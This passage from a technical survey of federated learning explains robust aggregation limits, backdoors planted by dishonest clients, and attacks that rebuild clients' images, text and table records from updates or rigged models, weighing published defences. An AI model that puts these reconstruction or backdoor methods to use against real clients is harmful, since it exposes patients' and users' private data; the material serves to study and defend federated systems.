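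Krum is proven to choose an update that points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. With 100 clients, 10 of them dishonest, the proof holds only if the true gradient is at least about 21 times as long as the typical error in one honest client's gradient. Larger batches reduce that error, but the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, so the condition eventually fails.

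### An error that no rule can remove

Some error remains even when all honest data come from the same distribution, because each client has only a finite sample. Yin and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of clients is dishonest and each client holds $s$ examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error much smaller than $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$, so quadrupling every client's data halves this lower bound.

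More data doesn't help when the clients differ in kind. Suppose the tenth client in the opening example is honest and is the only children's hospital in a consortium of ten. The correct average is then −1, so the median's answer of +1 is wrong. The server receives the same ten numbers whether that client is honest or dishonest, so it can't tell from them which answer is correct.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state the resulting limit exactly. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the honest updates and $\sigma^2$ their variance, meaning their mean squared distance from $\bar{x}$. For any rule whose error stays within a fixed multiple of that variance, the worst-case squared error is at least

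$$\frac{f}{n-2f}\,\sigma^2.$$

To see why, suppose ten clients, two of them dishonest, send eight 0s and two 1s. If the attackers sent the 1s, the honest updates are all 0, so a robust rule must return 0. But the attackers may instead have sent two of the 0s, which leaves honest updates of six 0s and two 1s, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule receives the same messages, so it still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, which matches the formula's value of 2/6.

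For 100 clients, the limit grows as follows. The last column gives the error as a multiple of $\sigma$, the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average.

| Dishonest clients | $f/(n-2f)$ | Worst-case error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 24.5 | 4.95 |

With 10 dishonest clients out of 100, no rule can achieve a multiple of the variance below 0.125. Bareilles and colleagues prove that MultiKrum's multiple is between 0.5 and 2.6, and Krum's is between 1.2 and 6.6. Krum does worse because it keeps a single update instead of averaging several. Bareilles and colleagues describe theirs as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related guarantee for a slightly modified version.

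The error in each round carries over into the trained model. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, derive lower bounds which imply that training may never reach the exact optimum. They add that the remaining error can disappear if the clients' data differ only mildly, or if the model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once, because the honest gradients can then shrink together.

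The size of the error also depends on how a theorem measures the differences between clients. Older bounds assume that honest gradients never differ by more than a fixed amount, which is false even for very simple models. In the earlier example where client B's errors count four times as much, the two gradients are $w-2$ and $4(w-6)$, which differ by 22 when the weight $w$ is 0 and by 278 when it is 100. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) allows the differences to grow with the overall gradient, and its bounds fit experiments better.

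### What happens to minority data

Robust rules can ignore minorities even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of clients split as evenly as possible between +1 and −1. The true mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum return +1 or −1, depending on which value the one extra client holds. In a test with 20 honest clients and some digits much more common than others, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum about 90% and the median about 80%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

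An attacker can make this worse without sending anything abnormal. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a *mimic* attack, in which the dishonest clients all copy one honest client. With five dishonest clients, the copied client's data count six times. Discarding outliers doesn't help, since the copies are as normal as the original.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*, in which the server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to those averages. With groups of two, the variance between honest groups halves, so a minority client is less likely to look like an outlier. But 10 attackers among 100 clients can spoil 10 of the 50 groups, doubling their share from 10% to 20%.

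Even when there are no attackers, a server that trims 20% of the values at each end discards 40% of the honest values for every weight. The number of attackers a hospital consortium assumes therefore affects how much unusual patients count, and it seems unwise to set that number high just to be safe.

### What theory says about backdoors

A limit on how far the weights move says little about backdoors, because none of the theorems above covers behaviour on particular inputs.

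Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, propose a theory based on how far malicious updates lie, on average, from honest ones. They argue that outlier detection and robust aggregation stop backdoors with a large deviation, while retraining the combined model on clean data removes those with a small deviation. An attacker can then succeed only with a deviation too small for the first defences and too large for retraining, and they conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no such gap.

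The theory assumes that most clients are honest and that the server holds a small clean dataset, for instance 1% to 4% of the training data. It allows for an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending anything. However, Fenaux and colleagues support their propositions with short verbal arguments, and one resulting claim conflicts with their own results. They state that every outlier-based defence removes a backdoor once the backdoor's deviation is large enough. Yet they defeat one such defence, median-of-means, which takes the median of group averages, by having just two of 20 clients send updates far larger than any honest one.

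Fenaux and colleagues support the conjecture with tests on two small image datasets. Three combined defences remained "undefeated" with eight attackers out of 20, but the backdoor still worked on about 12% to 38% of the inputs carrying the trigger. They designed the attacks against the outlier-based half of each combination, arguing that the best attack on that half is the best attack on the whole. If that argument is wrong, an attack aimed at both halves might do better.

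### Certificates for individual predictions

*Certified robustness* means a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same whatever a limited number of dishonest clients did. One way to get it is voting. For example, a server could split 100 clients into 20 separate groups of five, train one model per group, and let the 20 models vote on each input. A dishonest client can change only its own group's vote. If 14 models label a road sign "stop" and six label it "yield", three dishonest clients could narrow the vote only to 11 to 9, but four could force a tie, so the answer is certified against three.

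The guarantee holds for every kind of attack, including backdoors, but only if attackers can't join under many identities. The system has to train 20 models, and each learns from just five clients, which usually makes it less accurate. Unusual inputs are likely to produce close votes, which get no useful certificate. The proof covers only whether attackers could have changed the answer, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

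Client-level differential privacy gives a weaker certificate for the whole model, because it limits how much one client can change the probability of any outcome, including a backdoor in the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the probability of a backdoor is 1% without attackers, then, ignoring $\delta$, it is at most 2.7% with one attacker, 7.4% with two and 55% with four. With five attackers, the limit exceeds 100% and so no longer provides any guarantee.

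### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

All the robust rules in the table need to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the opening example, the server would learn only that the sum is −10, which ten clients each sending −1 would also produce.

The parties could in principle compute a robust rule on encrypted or secret-shared updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why this takes a lot of computation. An ordinary program comparing two numbers can stop at the first digit that differs, but the protected version has to process every digit because stopping early would reveal something about the numbers. A median needs many such comparisons for every model weight, and Krum with 1,000 clients requires computing 499,500 distances between full-length updates. The paper lists systems that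 compute robust rules on protected updates despite the computation required, along with SEAR, which runs the computation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor.

Bucketing, which splits the clients into groups, offers a compromise. Each group could run secure aggregation, and the server could then take the median of the group averages. Larger groups hide each client better, but they let each attacker corrupt an average that covers more clients. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, every group of ten might contain one.

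### Proving that a hidden update is small

A client can also prove that its hidden update obeys a size limit. It first publishes a *commitment* to each number in the update, which fixes the number without revealing it. A common type, the Pedersen commitment, has the form

$$c = m\,G + o\,H,$$

where $m$ is the number, $o$ is a random value that hides it, and $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group. The client then adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the squares of the committed numbers add up to no more than a limit. With a maximum length of 5, the update (3, 4) passes and (30, 40) fails. Adding commitments together gives a commitment to the sum, so the server can also check that the total it receives matches the updates that passed.

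RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN combine checks on hidden updates with secure aggregation. The overhead of these checks is an obstacle, especially for phones. If a commitment takes about 33 bytes, as on a typical 256-bit elliptic curve, committing separately to each of a million parameters takes about 33 megabytes, while the update itself takes about 4 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision.

Lesaignoux and colleagues use similar tools to protect against a server that cheats in the calculation instead. The server still sees every update in plain form, but it proves to the clients and outside auditors that it filtered and averaged the updates by the published rule. The public record reveals neither the individual updates nor which ones the server rejected. At the scales tested, generating and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs filled hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider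 this acceptable for institutions such as hospitals, where collecting the data takes far longer.

The filter compares the direction of each update with the average direction and rejects updates that differ too much. It does not limit an update's size. The updates (3, 4) and (300, 400) point the same way, so they get the same score, and the averaging step then restores their original lengths. The security theorem guarantees that the server applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule catches attackers.

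A size limit reduces the damage from crude attacks. If the server in the opening example accepts only values between −2 and 2, the attacker can send at most −2 and the mean is 0.7, close to the honest +1. But the attacker can still send any update within the limit. One attacker among 20 clients can shift the average by a twentieth of the limit in the same direction every round, which adds up to five times the limit after 100 rounds if nothing counteracts it. Honest clients may not counteract a backdoor, because their data don't contain the trigger. Fenaux and colleagues planted one this way with a single client out of 20, and it worked on about 90% of the inputs carrying the trigger. They report that a limit strict enough to prevent this would also greatly reduce the model's accuracy, because it shortens the honest updates too.

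## Experiments that rebuild training data from ordinary updates

An honest-but-curious server can spy on a client without sending anything false. After receiving the client's gradient, it can search on its own computers for data that would produce a matching one. This is harder to notice than an attack by a dishonest client, which has to send the server something false.

### Guessing an input and matching its gradient

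In the toy example, client B's gradient was −6. Suppose the server has to search for B's average instead of solving for it. It guesses 2, which would give a gradient of −2 and a squared mismatch of 16. The slope of that mismatch shows that a higher guess would reduce it. With a search step of 0.25, the guesses run 2, 4, 5, 5.5 and so on, approaching the true value of 6.

For images, the server runs the same search over every pixel at once. If $g$ is the client's gradient and $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$ are invented images with labels $y'_1, \dots, y'_N$, the server looks for the images and labels that minimise

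$$\mathrm{Dist}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_w\, \ell(x'_n, y'_n),\; g\Big) + \alpha\, R(x').$$

The first term measures how far apart the two gradients are. The second, $R$, is an *image prior*, a penalty for pictures that look unnatural, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A common choice is *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.1, while 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1.2. Photographs are mostly smooth, so this penalty steers the search away from noisy images.

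A generative model is a stronger prior. The server trains a network $G$ on public pictures to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. It then searches over $z$ and uses $G(z)$ in place of $x'$. This search has far fewer unknowns, and its results look like photographs even when they show the wrong thing. Du and colleagues found that such attacks worked better on large images but did badly on pictures unlike the generator's training data, such as cartoon drawings of guitars.

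Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They searched for images and labels together and recovered up to eight small images from the gradients of a small network. A 2020 refinement recovered the label directly from the gradient. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second is correct, the gradients for the three outputs are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, so the negative value identifies the correct class. In the same year, Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients instead of the distance between them, added a total variation penalty, and attacked single photographs of realistic size.

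### The case that the threat is small

By 2025, researchers had published dozens of these attacks, many of which depended on generous assumptions. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions by how easily a real server could satisfy them:

- Level 0: the gradient, the model, and the size and number of the inputs.
- Level 1: general knowledge, such as the smoothness of photographs.
- Level 2: data resembling the client's, for training a generator.
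- Level 3: details of local training, such as the learning rate and batch size.
- Level 4: batch normalisation statistics, which are averages that some networks compute over each batch.
- Level 5: tampering with the model or the protocol.

They consider only the first two levels readily available. Level 3 may be easier to reach than they suggest, because the server supplies the program that clients run in the standard arrangement Avent and colleagues describe.

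Du and colleagues then tested strong existing attacks under less favourable conditions. They scored the results with LPIPS, which uses a trained neural network to compare two pictures. Identical pictures score 0, and Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. These are the scores for four images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures:

| Local steps before reporting | Search over pixels | Search with a generator |
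|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 6 | 0.192 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |

The pixel search had already passed the threshold after two steps. In another test, the client trained on several small batches in turn, and telling the attacker the batch size hardly helped. After ten batches, the pixel search scored 0.1426 with the batch size and 0.1445 without it. Each extra batch added four new images as well as another step, so this test made the attacker's job harder in two ways at once.

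Batch size alone strongly affected how many images the attacks recovered. With five images in a batch, the pixel search recovered 67% of them well enough to count as a leak. With 20 it recovered 4%, and with 50 it recovered none. Du and colleagues use these figures to defend relying on average scores, but the same test shows that averages can hide the risk to the most exposed image. At a batch size of 20, the chance of recovering that image was still 47.5%. The generator attack recovered only 0.1% of images in batches of 100, but had an 8.75% chance of recovering the most exposed one.

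Some recovered pictures also lacked important details. Du and colleagues show clocks with their outlines intact but their hands at the wrong time, and signs that kept their background but lost their text.

To see how the threat changes during training, they attacked nine common image networks in each of 100 rounds. They scored the rebuilt images by PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. A PSNR of 20 means a typical error of 10% of the range from black to white, and a PSNR of 10 means 32%. For one network, VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds. Early in training, the gradient changes smoothly with small changes to an image, which makes the search easier. Later it changes more erratically.

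Architecture also had a large effect. Many networks contain *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the next layers unchanged, and cutting any one of them made the attack much less effective. On GoogLeNet, an older image network, the attack failed when it matched the whole gradient, scoring 0.205, but succeeded with a score of 0.088 when it matched only the gradient of the first multi-branch block, which has 2.27% of the parameters.

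Finally, Du and colleagues tested *quantisation*, which rounds every number in an update to one of a few levels. Many systems already use it to save bandwidth. In the best case, rounding to two bits stopped the attacks and lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. The victim had only ten images and took a single training step, which should have made the attack easier. However, their threshold for an acceptable defence was lenient, allowing accuracy to fall by up to 30%.

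### The case that the search was just bad

At the same 2025 security conference, Fan and colleagues tested their claim that poor searching caused the earlier failures. They ran an older attack on single images and found that the gradient of its final guess was still about 0.15 to 0.2 away from the target. Adding visible noise to the true images moved the gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack's guess matched the target gradient less closely than a noisy copy of the original would have. Restarting the search or temporarily enlarging its steps didn't help much.

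Their own attack, FedLeak, changes the search in two ways. The first is *partial gradient matching*, which at each step matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries. These tend to respond most strongly to changes in the input (the correlation was about 0.74). On CIFAR-10 with 32 images in a batch, matching 50% of the entries gave a PSNR of 21.3, compared with 15.1 for matching all of them and 18.9 for matching 15%. The GoogLeNet result above also supports partial matching, although the researchers who reported it reached the opposite conclusion about the threat.

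The second change, *gradient regularisation*, favours regions where the mismatch changes gently. Computing this penalty exactly would be too slow, so FedLeak approximates it by blending the slope at the current guess with the slope at a nearby point. Fan and colleagues give the example of minimising $x^2$ from 0.5 with a step size of 1, where ordinary gradient descent alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. The slopes at those two points are 1 and −1, and a blend of 70% and 30% gives 0.4, which moves the guess to 0.1. The example is a little misleading, because the published algorithm takes its second point uphill, where the slope of $x^2$ is larger and the step would grow. The improvement in the experiments is therefore more convincing than this explanation of it.

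To choose realistic conditions, Fan and colleagues surveyed medical applications and the default settings of software libraries. They chose batches of 16 to 64 images and networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. They simulated 100 clients and attacked at the start of training and every 2,000 rounds up to round 10,000. The server had the learning rate and batch size but no similar images or batch statistics.

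FedLeak reached a PSNR of 23.1 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, while three older attacks scored between 9.9 and 11.3. The hardest images were microscope pictures of lung and colon tissue, 224 pixels across:

| Local steps | FedLeak, PSNR | Typical pixel error | Best older attack, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.40 | 12% | 11.33 |
| 2 | 16.74 | 15% | 10.98 |
| 4 | 15.57 | 17% | 10.88 |
| 8 | 14.34 | 19% | 10.74 |
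| 12 | 13.55 | 21% | 10.43 |

Twelve training steps amount to one pass through a client's 200 images. In this harder setting, Fan and colleagues also asked three volunteers whether the recovered and original images showed largely the same thing. They said yes for 20.4% of FedLeak's images and 0.35% of the older attack's. Running 10,000 search steps took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

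### Why the two studies disagree

| Setting | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Earlier pixel and generator searches | FedLeak |
| Images in the local-steps test | 4 or 8, at 32 × 32 pixels | 16 per step, at 224 × 224 pixels |
| Local steps | 1 to 8 on the same images | 1 to 12 on successive batches |
| Network in that test | ResNet-18 with random weights | ResNet10, pre-trained on ImageNet |
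| Clients' learning rate | 0.01 in the training-stage test | 0.0001 |
| Rounds attacked | Each of the first 100, in the training-stage test | 0, 2,000, 4,000 and so on to 10,000 |
| What counts as a leak | LPIPS below 0.1 in most tests | PSNR above 10; volunteers' judgement |
| Quantisation levels tried | 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits | 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 bits |

Several of these differences can't explain the disagreement, because they made Fan's task harder. Larger images mean more unknowns, and FedLeak did better on random weights (a PSNR of 19.6) than on pre-trained ones (a PSNR of 17.7).

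The choice of attack explains much of the difference between the two teams' results. Geiping's method clearly failed when Fan and colleagues ran it on the tissue images, scoring 8.8 after a single step. The two teams therefore agree about the older attacks, and also that extra local steps protect the client.

Much of the remaining disagreement between the studies comes from how they define success. FedLeak's images had an LPIPS of 0.34 in the volunteers' setting, over three times the limit above which Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable. Scores on such different images are only roughly comparable, but the gap is wide. FedLeak's team reports a serious leak, but Du and colleagues would have counted the same result as a failed attack. The volunteers' answers suggest that some of the images revealed something, though most didn't.

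The learning rate may also matter. In the toy example, client B took two steps of size 0.5, and a server that divides the total change by the step size and by two gets 4.5 instead of 6. With steps of 0.001 it would get 5.997, because the weight hardly moves between steps and so the two gradients are nearly the same. Fan's clients used a very low learning rate, so their 12 steps may have behaved much like one large batch.

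On this evidence, Du's conclusion holds for the attacks Du tested but was too broad as a statement about gradient inversion in general. FedLeak shows that recognisable content can leak under common medical settings, but not that a server could recover sharp copies of patients' scans after a full pass of local training.

### Text

A rebuilt image of a face can be recognisable even if it is blurred, but one wrong word in a rebuilt sentence can change the diagnosis it reports. Text is also harder to search for, because an attacker can't gradually adjust "fever" until it becomes "cough". However, language models turn each *token* (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called its *embedding*, and the embeddings pass through linear layers, which leak mixtures of their inputs.

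Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, describe how DAGER, an attack from 2024, used this. If the rows of $Z$ are the client's embeddings and the layer computes $Q = ZW$, then the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q},$$

so every column of it is a mixture of the client's embeddings. Suppose "fever" is (1, 0, 2) and "cough" is (0, 1, 1). In any mixture of the two, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The embedding of "invoice", (1, 1, 0), breaks that rule, so the client can't have used it. DAGER runs a test like this on the whole vocabulary and then uses the next layer to work out the order of the words.

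The test has two weaknesses. First, a third independent word would fill all three dimensions of the example, and then every word would pass. In real models this happens when the number of tokens approaches the length of an embedding, often 768 or more. Second, noise may make a yes-or-no test reject the right word. If rounding turns a column (1, 1, 3) into (1.01, 0.98, 3.02), the exact rule no longer holds.

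TIGER replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance, which it reduces by moving arbitrary starting embeddings closer to the space that the gradient spans. It recovers one position at a time in models that process text from left to right, but where every word can influence every other, it searches all positions together and adds a penalty to avoid returning the same word repeatedly.

Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on two of Google's Gemma models with text from Wikipedia. Without any defence, it did slightly better than DAGER. When they added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER still scored over 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of matching words. On the second type of model, TIGER reached 60% with batches of up to 16 sequences. Because ROUGE-1 ignores word order, the recovered sentences may still be scrambled, so these results are weaker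 than exact recovery.

### One client reading the others' sentences

In both DAGER and TIGER, the attacker is a server that sees one client's update. A client sees only successive versions of the shared model, in which everyone's updates are already combined. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a client can sometimes recover other people's sentences word for word from these versions.

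The attacker begins with the subtraction that client A could do in the toy example. The change in the model, divided by the learning rate, gives the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ clients. Removing the attacker's own gradient leaves the average of the others:

$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

Secure aggregation offers no protection here, because this attacker needs only the sum.

The attack then repeats a cycle:

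1. **List the words.** Many models keep a table with one row of numbers per token. A row for input tokens changes only if somebody's text contained that token, so the non-zero rows give the vocabulary of everybody's sentences.
2. **Guess sentences.** The attacker builds sentences one word at a time from that list. A second table, which the model uses to predict the next word, helps to choose. The gradient row for "diabetes" contains traces of the model's internal state after each phrase that "diabetes" followed. The attacker runs the model on "the patient has" and checks whether the resulting state points in the same direction as that row. The model's own sense of which words usually follow also counts a little.
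3. **Verify.** The attacker computes the gradient that a guessed sentence would produce and compares it with $R$, token by token. If the sentence was really in the data, its gradient should appear in $R$ at one consistent scale. Suppose the guess predicts (2, 4) for "patient" and (1, 3) for "has", and $R$ contains (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.75). Both are a quarter of the prediction, which supports the guess. Words that also occur in other people's sentences often fail this test, so the attack requires only three tokens to agree, including one near the end.
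4. **Subtract.** The attacker removes the verified sentences' gradients from $R$. What remains is less crowded, and sentences that were too faint before may now pass the test.

The cycle ends when a pass finds nothing new. In the main test, four other clients each contributed 32 film-review sentences, of up to 16 tokens, to a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and subtraction allowed seven more passes to recover another 49.

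DAGER's test breaks down when the number of tokens nears the embedding length. Shrikanth and colleagues report up to 80.2% exact recovery from mixtures with as many as four times more tokens than that. Their appendix reports higher figures for smaller mixtures, including 123 of 128 sentences from a set of Enron emails. The three earlier attacks they tried recovered no sentence exactly in any setting. This comparison is unfair to DAGER, which can't recover the last token of a sentence and so can't score an exact match in this test, however well it recovers the rest.

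The abstract also claims 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence was real. This held for the short film reviews, but precision on the Enron data was 80% with a sentence limit of 64 tokens and 67% with a limit of 96. Recovery also fell to about 40% with 512 sentences in the mixture and towards zero as more text was added. The attack is a greater concern for a handful of law firms tuning a model together than for a million phone users.

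The full attack also works on only one family of models, *parallel-residual* models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which two parts of each block process the same input side by side. A reduced version accepted 57 sentences on GPT-2, 38 of them correct, and recovered seven of 32 on the larger Mistral-7B. The attack also assumes that clients tune all the weights, including both word tables. Du and colleagues point out that clients who adapt large models often train and send only a small part of the weights, which would remove the evidence this attack uses.

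The formal description of the attack assumes that clients send raw gradients from a single step. This assumption may not limit the attack much, since recovery didn't change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. The attack recovered no sentences when the server used FedAdam, which rescales every number in the combined update and, in the first round, brings large and small entries to nearly the same size. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

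### Tables

Errors are harder to spot in reconstructed table records than in reconstructed photographs. A blend of two photographs looks like a blend, but if an attack blends a 52-year-old earning 31,000 with a 34-year-old earning 58,000, the result is a plausible 43-year-old earning 44,500. An attacker who recovers one record in ten correctly gains much less without a way to tell which one it is.

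*No More Guessing* reviews earlier ways for an attacker to judge which rebuilt values are correct. In a 2023 attack by Vero and colleagues, the attacker repeats the whole search ten to thirty times and trusts only the quarter of the values that vary least between runs. This gives an estimate of confidence, but it takes a lot of computing and leaves gaps in the records. Two later attacks recover exact records and can check them, but only when the batch contains fewer records than each record has columns. That is normal for images, which have thousands of pixels, but rare for tables with a dozen columns.

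*No More Guessing* removes that restriction with a test that certifies when the attacker has isolated a single record. The method requires the server to choose the weights of the first layer, so only a malicious server can use it. A server that only observes updates still has difficulty verifying a table row recovered from a large batch.

### Defences that alter the update

Clients can defend against these attacks by perturbing their updates before sending them, but this always reduces accuracy somewhat. A defence that works against an old attack may also fail against the next one. For example, the same noise that defeated DAGER, the 2024 attack, left its successor, TIGER, largely effective.

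| Defence | What happened in the experiments | Did it face an attack designed for altered updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Stopped image attacks at two bits; TIGER still recovered text from quantised gradients | Yes |
| Pruning (sending only the largest entries) | Stopped the attack in three of four image tests | Yes |
| Clipping | Failed in two of four image tests; had no effect on the client attack | Yes |
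| Added noise | Stopped image attacks and the client attack; TIGER withstood moderate noise | Yes for images and the server's text attack; no for the client attack |
| Soteria, OUTPOST and Guardian, which alter selected parts of the update | Stopped FedLeak only with a large loss of accuracy | Only a general-purpose attack |
| Encrypting only the largest entries | FedLeak did badly with the smallest entries alone | No |

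The image results for the first four rows come from Du and colleagues, who used ROG, a 2023 attack designed for compressed and noisy gradients. That is a better test than most defences get, but ROG isn't very strong. In Fan's experiments on tissue images, it scored a PSNR of about 11 with no defence, far below FedLeak. Nobody in these studies adapted FedLeak to two-bit updates, which would test Du's most promising defence. Fan and colleagues found that quantisation could push FedLeak's PSNR below 10, but this left the model with 10% accuracy, and they tested no level between four bits and one.

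Noise gave similarly mixed results. Fan and colleagues combined Soteria with differentially private training and could still make out some content at an $\varepsilon$ of 1,000, but not at 100. An $\varepsilon$ of 100 guarantees practically no privacy, so a stronger attack could still succeed at that level. Shrikanth and colleagues' client attack recovered nothing at any noise level they tried, but its verification step requires a close match, and they didn't test looser tolerances.

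Changing how clients train seems to reduce accuracy less than perturbing the updates they send. In Fan's tests, going from one local step to 12 reduced FedLeak's PSNR from about 18 to 13.5, while the model's accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%. Letting the server see only the sum of clients' updates protected the data better. FedLeak deteriorated sharply with two clients in the sum and failed with three, which together contributed 576 images. However, the cryptographic protocol added about 700 seconds of computing per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for local training.

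To reduce that overhead, Fan and colleagues suggest encrypting only the largest 80% of the entries in an update, because FedLeak recovered very little from the smallest 20%. But FedLeak was designed to target large entries, while the division attack on a linear layer works on entries of any size. Dividing a weight gradient of (0.006, 0.015) by a bias gradient of 0.003 still returns the input (2, 5), so a neuron with a small error signal could expose a training example through the entries that this scheme leaves unencrypted.

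## Experiments in which the server sends out a rigged model

While a curious server can use only what it learns from the gradients it receives, a malicious server can also choose the weights it sends out, so the client computes the gradient of a function that the server designed. In the linear-layer example, the server could recover only a blend of two inputs, (2.5, 4.0), because both triggered the same neuron. A server that sets the weights can make a neuron respond to only one of the inputs.

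### Sorting images by brightness

In 2022, Fowl and colleagues published a way to do this for a whole batch. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, known as *binning*. The server gives every neuron in a linear layer the same weights, so that they all compute the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness. It gives each neuron a different bias, so that each switches on at a different value of that quantity.

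Suppose a client trains on two images of two pixels each. Image A is (0.2, 0.4), with an average brightness of 0.3, and image B is (0.7, 0.3), with an average of 0.5. The server gives each of three neurons the weights (0.5, 0.5) and sets their biases to −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. With a ReLU after the layer, the neurons switch on when the average brightness is above 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The server also gives them identical outgoing weights, so an image has the same error signal at every neuron it switches on. In this example, that signal is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B.

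| Neuron switches on above | Images that switch it on | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A and B | (0.11, 0.11) | 0.3 | (0.37, 0.37) |
| 0.4 | B | (0.07, 0.03) | 0.1 | (0.7, 0.3) |
| 0.6 | None | (0, 0) | 0 | None |
| First row minus second | A | (0.04, 0.08) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) |

The second neuron gives the server image B directly. The first gives only a grey blend, but subtracting the second neuron's gradients removes B and leaves an exact copy of A. For neighbouring neurons $r$ and $r+1$, the calculation is

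$$x = \frac{\partial \ell/\partial w_r - \partial \ell/\partial w_{r+1}}{\partial \ell/\partial b_r - \partial \ell/\partial b_{r+1}}.$$

The method still returns a blend if two images fall between the same two thresholds. To make that unlikely, the server uses similar images of its own to space the thresholds so that each interval contains an equal share of images. In a batch of 64 images, each image has about a 61% chance of being alone in its interval if there are 128 intervals, and a 94% chance if there are 1,000.

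This recovers the image itself only if the linear layer comes first, so Fowl and colleagues inserted two extra layers near the input. Clients know which architecture they agreed on, so they can easily spot the addition. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) adds that the standard functions for loading a model either report an error when they find unexpected layers or ignore those layers, so the attack may fail even if nobody is looking for it.

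A 2025 attack by Shi and colleagues does not change the model's architecture. It applies binning to the linear layers at the end of the network to recover processed summaries of the images, then reconstructs the images with a decoder that the server has trained on similar data.

### Trap weights and moving thresholds

Boenisch and colleagues proposed *trap weights*, which are random except that the negative ones are larger in magnitude. Most inputs then fail to activate a given neuron. If exactly one input in a batch activates it, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that input. In an image network, the server also sets the earlier filters to pass the picture through unchanged.

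Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, prove a limit on this approach. A neuron switches on for every record on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only records at the edge of the data. If three patients are 23, 41 and 67, a neuron that reads only age can isolate the youngest or the oldest, but not the 41-year-old. For random data with a fixed number of columns, the share of records that a server can isolate shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. The limit restricts attacks on tables most, because tables have few columns.

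Diana and colleagues' own attack uses parallel boundaries called *hyperplanes*. It avoids the limit by subtracting neighbouring neurons, as binning does, but it finds the thresholds by searching, so the server needs no similar data. The server sends the same client the same weights every round, changing only the biases. If two neighbouring thresholds give the same result, no record lies between them. If the results differ, the server divides that interval more finely in the next round. It also sets large biases in the final layer so that the model gives every class nearly the same probability. This keeps each record's error signal constant, which makes the rounds comparable.

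They tested the attack on 4,096 records from smartphone motion sensors, each with 561 columns, using 1,000 neurons:

| Rounds | Hyperplane attack, records recovered | Trap weights, records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 31.9% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 0.62% |
| 30 | 99.1% | 1.38% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 2.23% |

On photographs, the hyperplane attack recovered the whole batch within ten rounds at every batch size Diana and colleagues tried. These near-perfect results depend on strong conditions. The client must take a single step on its entire dataset and use the same data in every round. A hospital that joins every round could have all its data exposed, while a phone that joins once would reveal very little. Diana and colleagues leave open the problem of attacking clients that train on several small batches.

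### Models trained together with a secret decoder

Binning and trap weights leave patterns in the weights that a person could recognise. In SEER, a 2024 attack by Garov and colleagues, the server instead trains the shared model to leak images. The server chooses a property that only one image in a batch is likely to have, such as being the darkest, then trains the model jointly with a secret decoder. The decoder learns to cancel the gradients of all the other images and rebuild the chosen one.

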